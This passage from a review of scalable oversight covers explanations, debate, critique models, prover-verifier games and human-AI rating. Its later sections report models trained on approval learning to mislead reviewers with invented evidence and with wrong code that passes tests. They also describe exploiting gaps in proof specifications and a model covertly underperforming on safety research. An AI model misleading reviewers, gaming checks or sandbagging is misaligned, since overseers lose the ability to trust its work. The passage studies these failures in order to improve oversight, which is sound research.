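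One result doesn't fit any of these accounts neatly. The reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* found that real highlights raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 10 percentage points, similar examples by 8, and highlights on random words by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights can't help people verify a prediction. But the AI was much more accurate than people on this task, so people may have improved by following it more often when the display looked like an explanation. If so, the result is more a warning against using accuracy as evidence of verification than a counterexample to the theory.

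### Cases that fit the theory badly

Fok and Weld label the study of matching parts as not enabling verification, even though people caught more errors with the boxes. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite it as an example of explanations that reveal a model's errors. The label looks reasonable in hindsight, because the boxes mainly made people more suspicious, and a theory about verification doesn't have to explain gains that come from suspicion.

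Filtered highlights fit the theory less well. They are feature attributions, and Fok and Weld use sentiment analysis as their main example of a task where highlights don't allow verification. Yet people who saw filtered highlights on random reviews made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Fok and Weld do allow for degrees of verification, but the likelihood ratio for a highlighted word rose only modestly, from 1.6 to 2.1. Because the reduction in mistakes comes from a single small comparison, it counts against a strict version of the theory but doesn't refute it.

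People can easily compare an input with its nearest neighbors from the predicted class, but that doesn't make the prediction easy to check, because examples from other classes might match the input just as well.

An explanation can also help people without letting them verify the prediction. Two misclassified neighbors show that the model does badly on similar cases, even though they don't show what the person earns. People who noticed this weakness became more confident in their own judgment. *Explanations are a Means to an End* argues more generally that verifiability matches usefulness only when the explanation itself reveals the right answer. Even a plain statement of the model's overall accuracy can be more useful than a detailed explanation if it leads people to use what they already know.

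This objection is convincing against the claim that explanations help *only* by letting people verify predictions. It is weaker against the narrower claim, because signs that the model is unreliable also appear more often when the prediction is wrong.

### Judging verifiability before the result

The theory could be circular. If researchers call an explanation verifiable because it helped people, they can't then use its verifiability to explain why it helped.

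Fok and Weld labeled the explanations in their table by whether they enable verification. All five that they labeled as enabling it produced complementary performance, and none of the other 24 clearly did. But Fok and Weld assigned the labels to studies with known results, and they don't report asking anyone to rate the explanations without knowing those results. In two of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written rationales. Fok and Weld labeled only the successful one as enabling verification. It was interactive, which may justify the difference, but a reader can't tell whether they would have made the same choice before knowing the results.

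They object to a common definition of "appropriate reliance" for a similar reason. Under that definition, following the AI is appropriate if its answer turns out to be right, so nobody can judge the decision until the outcome is known. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly criticizes complementary performance as a measure of relative accuracy that researchers can calculate only afterward and that ignores what it took to achieve the gain.

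A newer definition makes the circularity explicit. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure the verifiability of a language model's written justifications by how often raters who read them correctly judge whether the answer is right. Their score gives equal weight to four groups of answers:

- wrong answers that are easy to judge without the justification
- wrong answers that are hard to judge without it
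- correct answers that are easy to judge without it
- correct answers that are hard to judge without it

Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The score is a sensible way to measure whether justifications help people judge answers, but it can't explain why they help, because any justification that helps is verifiable by definition.

The experiments that use the score are more informative. Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications as numbered steps, in more formal language, or in simpler language, without changing their content. Every rewrite lowered the score on grade-school math problems, by up to 0.08, and the effects on other questions were small or inconsistent. Adding new information worked better. Comparing a math solution with alternatives and pointing out disagreements raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each factual claim and marking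 the doubtful ones raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

This suggests that content matters more than presentation, which seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that interactive displays of the same math solutions helped students find errors. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues tested the rewrites on language models, which probably gain little from a layout that makes text easier for people to follow. Their study of 19 students used only the original justifications, which didn't help (the students were right 84% of the time without them and 81% with them). Marking doubtful claims also gives raters a second opinion that they can follow without verifying anything.

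The maze experiments avoid the circularity because they tested predictions that could have failed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) predicted how harder mazes and easier explanations would affect overreliance. Fok and Weld's conjecture about the maze with three exits could also turn out to be false, but it has not been tested.

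A similar test could cover the designs in the first table. Researchers would use labeled test data to measure how often each display's warning signs appear with wrong and correct predictions. They would also measure how long people need to check for those signs. Then, before anyone sees the test's results, they would predict which displays will most help people tell wrong predictions from correct ones.

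Two results would count strongly against the theory. The first is that a display with a reliable sign that people notice and can check quickly fails to improve their judgment in a large enough study. The second is that a sham display, such as boxes in random places, improves their judgment as much as the real one. The random highlights on hotel reviews come closest to the second result, but that finding concerns only accuracy. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have predicted which of several designs would improve judgment and then tested those predictions on the same cases.

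## Applying these designs to AI systems more capable than their reviewers

By late 2026, people often have to review AI work that they could not have produced themselves. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

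The accept-or-reject task is harder when the AI system is more capable than its reviewer. The reviewer may not know enough to judge the evidence, and the output may be too long to check. Training may also have taught the system to give answers its judge approves of, whether or not they are right.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, and no research on how people could review large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. Existing experiments imitate the problem on a small scale, usually by giving reviewers less knowledge, time or information than the model has.

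### Help from an unreliable model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than typical participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the researchers compare those answers with what experts know.

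The participants answered questions from two collections, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, many on specialist subjects. QuALITY contains questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes participants had per question. Participants could chat freely with a language model.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
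| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores by a wide margin. But each column is based on four people and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each group who scored higher alone (84% and 89%) than the model. The exclusions fit the design, which assumes the model outperforms its users, but they removed the people it was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which showed them which methods worked. Reviewers of a system that knows more than they do would not have that feedback.

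On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story. On MMLU, they had no source to check, so they asked about each answer choice separately in a new chat and looked for inconsistencies. Still, when the four people's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU.

### Critiques that point to a mistake

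A model can also help by pointing out specific flaws in an answer, because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Some people also saw eight critiques written by a language model. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

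The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when people had help and 73% when they did not. People with help wrote more critiques, so these figures imply that false alarms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary and valid critiques from 0.62 to 0.96. The model also seemed to detect some flaws it didn't describe, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap between detecting and describing flaws closes in larger models.

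*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of the code. OpenAI used the ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT, which caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

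When reviewers started from the critic's comments, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone. These teams reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself, but more than people without help. The teams were no more thorough than the critic alone, so the reviewers mainly helped by removing imaginary bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who could read the critique confirmed a serious one in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers found a serious problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic's warnings were therefore informative, though some of the difference may be due to critiques persuading reviewers. Reviewers would also have to spend time on the warnings that did not lead to a serious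 problem, which were about three quarters of the total.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed the model instead of giving the reviewer an assistant. They trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. As with a certificate, the verifier should accept correct solutions, and no wrong solution should be able to fool it. Training went in rounds:

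1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practices two roles. As a "helpful" prover it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it tries to write wrong ones that do.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round starts with a fresh verifier and prover.

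In the version that worked best, the prover lost 1 point for any solution with a verifier score at or below the average for that problem. If a solution scored 0.4 above average, the prover gained 0.4 points when the solution fitted its role (correct for a helpful prover, wrong for a sneaky one) and lost 0.4 points when it didn't.

The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, the solutions were correct much more often than the original model's, but only about as easy to check.

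When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for right answers, it became more accurate than the helpful prover, but people had more trouble judging its solutions. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The researchers call the accuracy a model loses by staying readable a "legibility tax".

The paper also reports that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which suggests that wrong solutions that fool a small model also tend to fool people. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. The method also needs problems with known answers, which nobody has for questions on which a model surpasses every expert.

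### Debate with human judges

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using QuALITY stories that only the debaters could read. In each of three rounds, each debater could write up to 150 words and quote the story. Software marked every quotation that matched the text exactly, and the judges knew to trust only the marked quotations.

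| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question and two possible answers | 60% |
| One model arguing for an answer, wrong half the time | 78% |
| Two models debating | 88% |

Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference, much like the interactive displays in earlier experiments.

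The 60% figure exaggerates the benefit of debate for most practical purposes, because those judges had no information about the story. The comparison with a single adviser is more useful, but that adviser was wrong half the time, which makes it much less reliable than most real systems.

The marked quotations were essential because without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. The judges also lacked only information, which quotations can supply. Nobody knows whether debate helps as much when the judge can read all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, from 2022, in which debates between people did not help judges who were short of time.

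### When training rewards the reviewer's approval

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. Reviewers rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If reviewers miss certain kinds of mistakes, this process can reward the language model for making them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers about QuALITY stories. They could read the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

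| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the increase. People also spent at least as long on the later outputs, so carelessness can't explain it either. The third row is less direct evidence because it uses two tests in place of human approval, but this was reasonable because the students relied on simple tests of their own.

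Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within the same argument, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote.

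These models were small by today's standards, and reviewers with more time might have caught more errors. As a check, Wen and colleagues also rewarded other models for correct output. Those models misled people much less often, which suggests that the problem comes from rewarding approval rather than from training itself.

An explanation can lose its value as evidence when a model learns to avoid the flaws reviewers look for. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and the explanation contradicts itself in 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the correct ones. Of the 80 answers without a contradiction, 8 are wrong, so an answer with a consistent explanation has a 10% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all answers. Now suppose the model learns to avoid contradictions because reviewers reject answers whose explanations contain them. If all the contradictions disappear but the same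 20 answers are still wrong, the chance of an error is 20% even when the explanation is consistent, and checking for contradictions no longer helps reviewers find errors.

The same could happen to any warning sign that the model can remove without fixing the mistake. Signs that depend on something outside the model's control should stay reliable for longer. For example, software that checks quotations for exact matches will reject an invented quotation, but the model can still choose a real one that is misleading.

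Training a model to be persuasive doesn't always make its judges less accurate. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. In a debate, an opponent can point out weak arguments, whereas a single adviser goes unchallenged. Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded the prover for being convincing, but the reward depended on known correct answers too, and they kept training the verifier on solutions designed to fool it.

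### Combining human and AI raters

The newest studies examine how people can add to the judgment of an AI system that rates at least as well as they do. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

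The AI was less accurate than people (60.5% against 71.3%) on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

They then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict. People with this display did better than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and about as well when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but made people significantly less accurate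 than unaided raters when it was wrong. A one-round debate between two AI outputs neither helped nor harmed raters.

With the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that increase may come from practice, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later test with more practiced raters, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adjusting the help as raters improve.

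Two studies from 2026 cover more kinds of task and are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions on knowledge, long texts, reasoning and deception. GPT-5-mini alone was 68.9% accurate, and choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. On questions where the model was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

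Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as recognizing unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Without help, a majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0%, but no method came close. Even with the best rule for each setup, choosing between the two answers was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using whichever source was more accurate overall.

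AI help also made people's judgments more like the model's:

| Kind of help | Human accuracy when the model was wrong | Change when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three candidate answers with reasons | 36.7% alone, 20.6% with help | +7.3 points |
| Task split into parts, many already filled in | 36.2% alone, 21.8% with help | +11.5 points |

People corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but total accuracy does not show this drop because it changed by 2 points or less. When the top candidate was wrong and another was right, people seldom picked the right one (11% of the time on one set of deception questions). The comparison is limited because the researchers did not design it to isolate the effect of the help, and because "wrong" refers to the model's separate answer to the question, not to the advice that people saw.

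The difference between these results and those of the Google DeepMind study fits the earlier experiments with quoted evidence. Raters could judge quotations for themselves, whereas candidate answers and pre-filled parts mostly encouraged them to agree. However, no study has compared the two kinds of help on the same questions with a recent model. Shi and colleagues also selected tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so even their experiment doesn't show what happens when the AI is far better than people.

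### Machine-checked proofs

Checking takes people the least effort when a computer can do all of it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that tests whether every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. People don't have to read the proof, which can run to thousands of lines. The author's persuasiveness doesn't matter either, because the program accepts only valid steps.

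A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a sorting program $f$ with a proof that it works, and writes the requirement as

$$\text{for every list } x,\ f(x) \text{ is in ascending order}$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The company also needed to require that $f(x)$ contain exactly the same items as $x$.

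The reviewer therefore has to check only the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, instead of the whole proof. That is far less to read, but it can take expertise, because a statement about advanced mathematics may depend on many definitions. Training a system only to get its proofs accepted could also lead it to exploit any gap in the statement. For important results, it makes sense for someone other than the system to write the statement and test it on simple cases such as the empty list.

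Ordinary software tests offer a weaker version of the same protection, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, as happened with the wrong programs that passed all the students' tests. Many tasks also have no formal statement to prove, so a proof assistant cannot confirm that a summary is fair or that a research plan is sensible.

### What is likely to carry over

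The designs most likely to work with more capable systems are those that give the reviewer a small piece of evidence from an independent source. Examples are a quotation that settles a factual question, an input that makes a program crash, and a formal statement with a checked proof. The reviewer needs to understand the evidence but not how the system found it, so the evidence is no harder to read when the system is more capable.

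Nearest-neighbor displays partly fit this description. The bird classifiers in the earlier experiments almost certainly identified birds better than their lay reviewers did, and the exemplars' labels did not come from the classifier. But the classifier selects which exemplars appear. None of those experiments tested a classifier trained to get reviewers' approval. Such a classifier might learn to retrieve the photos that make its label look most convincing.

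Reasoning displays are less certain to help, because the reviewer must be able to judge each step. Filtered highlights are also limited, because they keep what people already consider relevant, but a more capable system may be right for reasons people don't recognize.

These designs are also largely untested on long outputs. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program. Xu and colleagues found that dividing a long output into parts, an obvious remedy, gave no benefit for detecting deception. They suspect this was because the parts focused on what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI was being deceptive.

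A designer could adapt the experiment of Wen and colleagues to test whether a display still helps reviewers detect errors after the model is trained on their approval. Reviewers would judge a model's outputs with the display, the model would train on their approval, and new reviewers would judge the trained model's outputs with the same display. If the new reviewers detect a smaller share of the errors, the model has learned to make errors that the display doesn't help people detect. None of the studies of neighbors, matching parts, filtered highlights or reasoning displays included such a test.

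Even a display that passed would reveal little about work that a system leaves out or does badly on purpose. For example, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.
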